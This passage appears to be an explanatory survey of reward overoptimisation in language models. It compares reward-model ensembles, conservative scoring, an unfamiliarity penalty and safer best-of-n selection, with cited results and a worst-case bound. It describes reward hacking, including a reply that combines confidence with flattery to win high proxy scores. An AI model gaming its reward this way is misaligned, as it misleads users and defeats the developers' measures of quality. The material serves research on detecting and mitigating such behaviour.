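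HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. As stated, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, but it fails for some. Suppose a reply's true reward is 1 if its proxy score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then 0.41 for one draw, 0.63 for the best of four, 0.30 for the best of 20 and almost 1 for the best of 1,000. A search for a single peak could settle on about four draws and miss the much better results from far larger numbers of draws.

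### Ensembles and conservative rewards

A developer can train several reward models and distrust the scores on which they disagree. Suppose five models score two replies as follows.

| | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with a, c, d | 7, 7, 7, 6, 7 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Reply with a, b, c, d | 9, 9, 2, 9, 9 | 7.6 | 2 |

One model has learned to give low scores to replies that combine confidence with flattery. Averaging the scores still favours the harmful reply, while using the lowest score favours the better one. A third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the first reply scores 6.72 and the second 3.68.

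Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these methods using a larger reward model as the true reward. Each ensemble had five models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 75% over single models. The lowest-score and variance methods showed no overoptimisation with up to 12,500 draws, but averaging did.

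In reinforcement learning, the two conservative methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it completely only with a small KL penalty of 0.01, which had no notable effect on performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance significantly. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend combining restraints, because weaker optimisation does not fix an unreliable reward, and a better-shaped reward can still fail if it is optimised too much.

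Using an ensemble of five reward models requires training and running all five. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites the extra memory and computation as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single model instead.

Ensembles also fail when all their members make the same mistake. If the raters never saw confident flattery, all five models might give it a 9. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members shared error patterns. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

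Yu and colleagues measure unfamiliarity instead of disagreement. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. If the network predicts poorly for a new response, that response is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a 3-billion-parameter language model generated 512 responses to each question.

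| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3% at its best number of draws, so the penalty did more than undo the damage from oversampling. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked best. The penalty network was trained only on responses to GSM8K questions, which suggests that the method can carry over to other tasks. The method adds two network evaluations per response, which can run in parallel with the reward model. Some of the gain may come from favouring familiar answer formats, which could also penalise a good but original response.

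### Safer selection from many replies

Other methods change how a system selects from its samples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can get worse once the number of samples, n, passes a threshold. Its alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much selection can raise the probability of replies that the original model rarely writes. Beyond a certain number of samples, the method stops raising the proxy score, so extra samples no longer make the results worse. The developer still has to choose the strength of the limit.

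Sriraman and Block (2026) report in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the simpler method, best-of-n with a well-chosen n, mostly outperformed InferenceTimePessimism in those experiments or matched it with fewer draws. They prove that it is also optimal for winning pairwise comparisons if the reward model compares typical replies accurately. Their own variant of best-of-n has a similar guarantee and does not get worse as n grows.

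Two other methods adapt to the reward model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) selects aggressively when the reward scores have light tails and cautiously when they have heavy ones. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models and calibrates their weights, which reduced reward hacking in mathematics and in questions about images.

No selection method can fully compensate for a poor proxy. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the average true reward of any method falls short of a good policy's by at least

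¼ × √(C × ε²)

where ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on the original model's replies, and C measures how rarely that model writes the good policy's replies. If the good policy always gives one ideal reply, which the original model writes 1% of the time, then C = 100. With a typical proxy error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall can be at least 0.25, however much compute the method uses.
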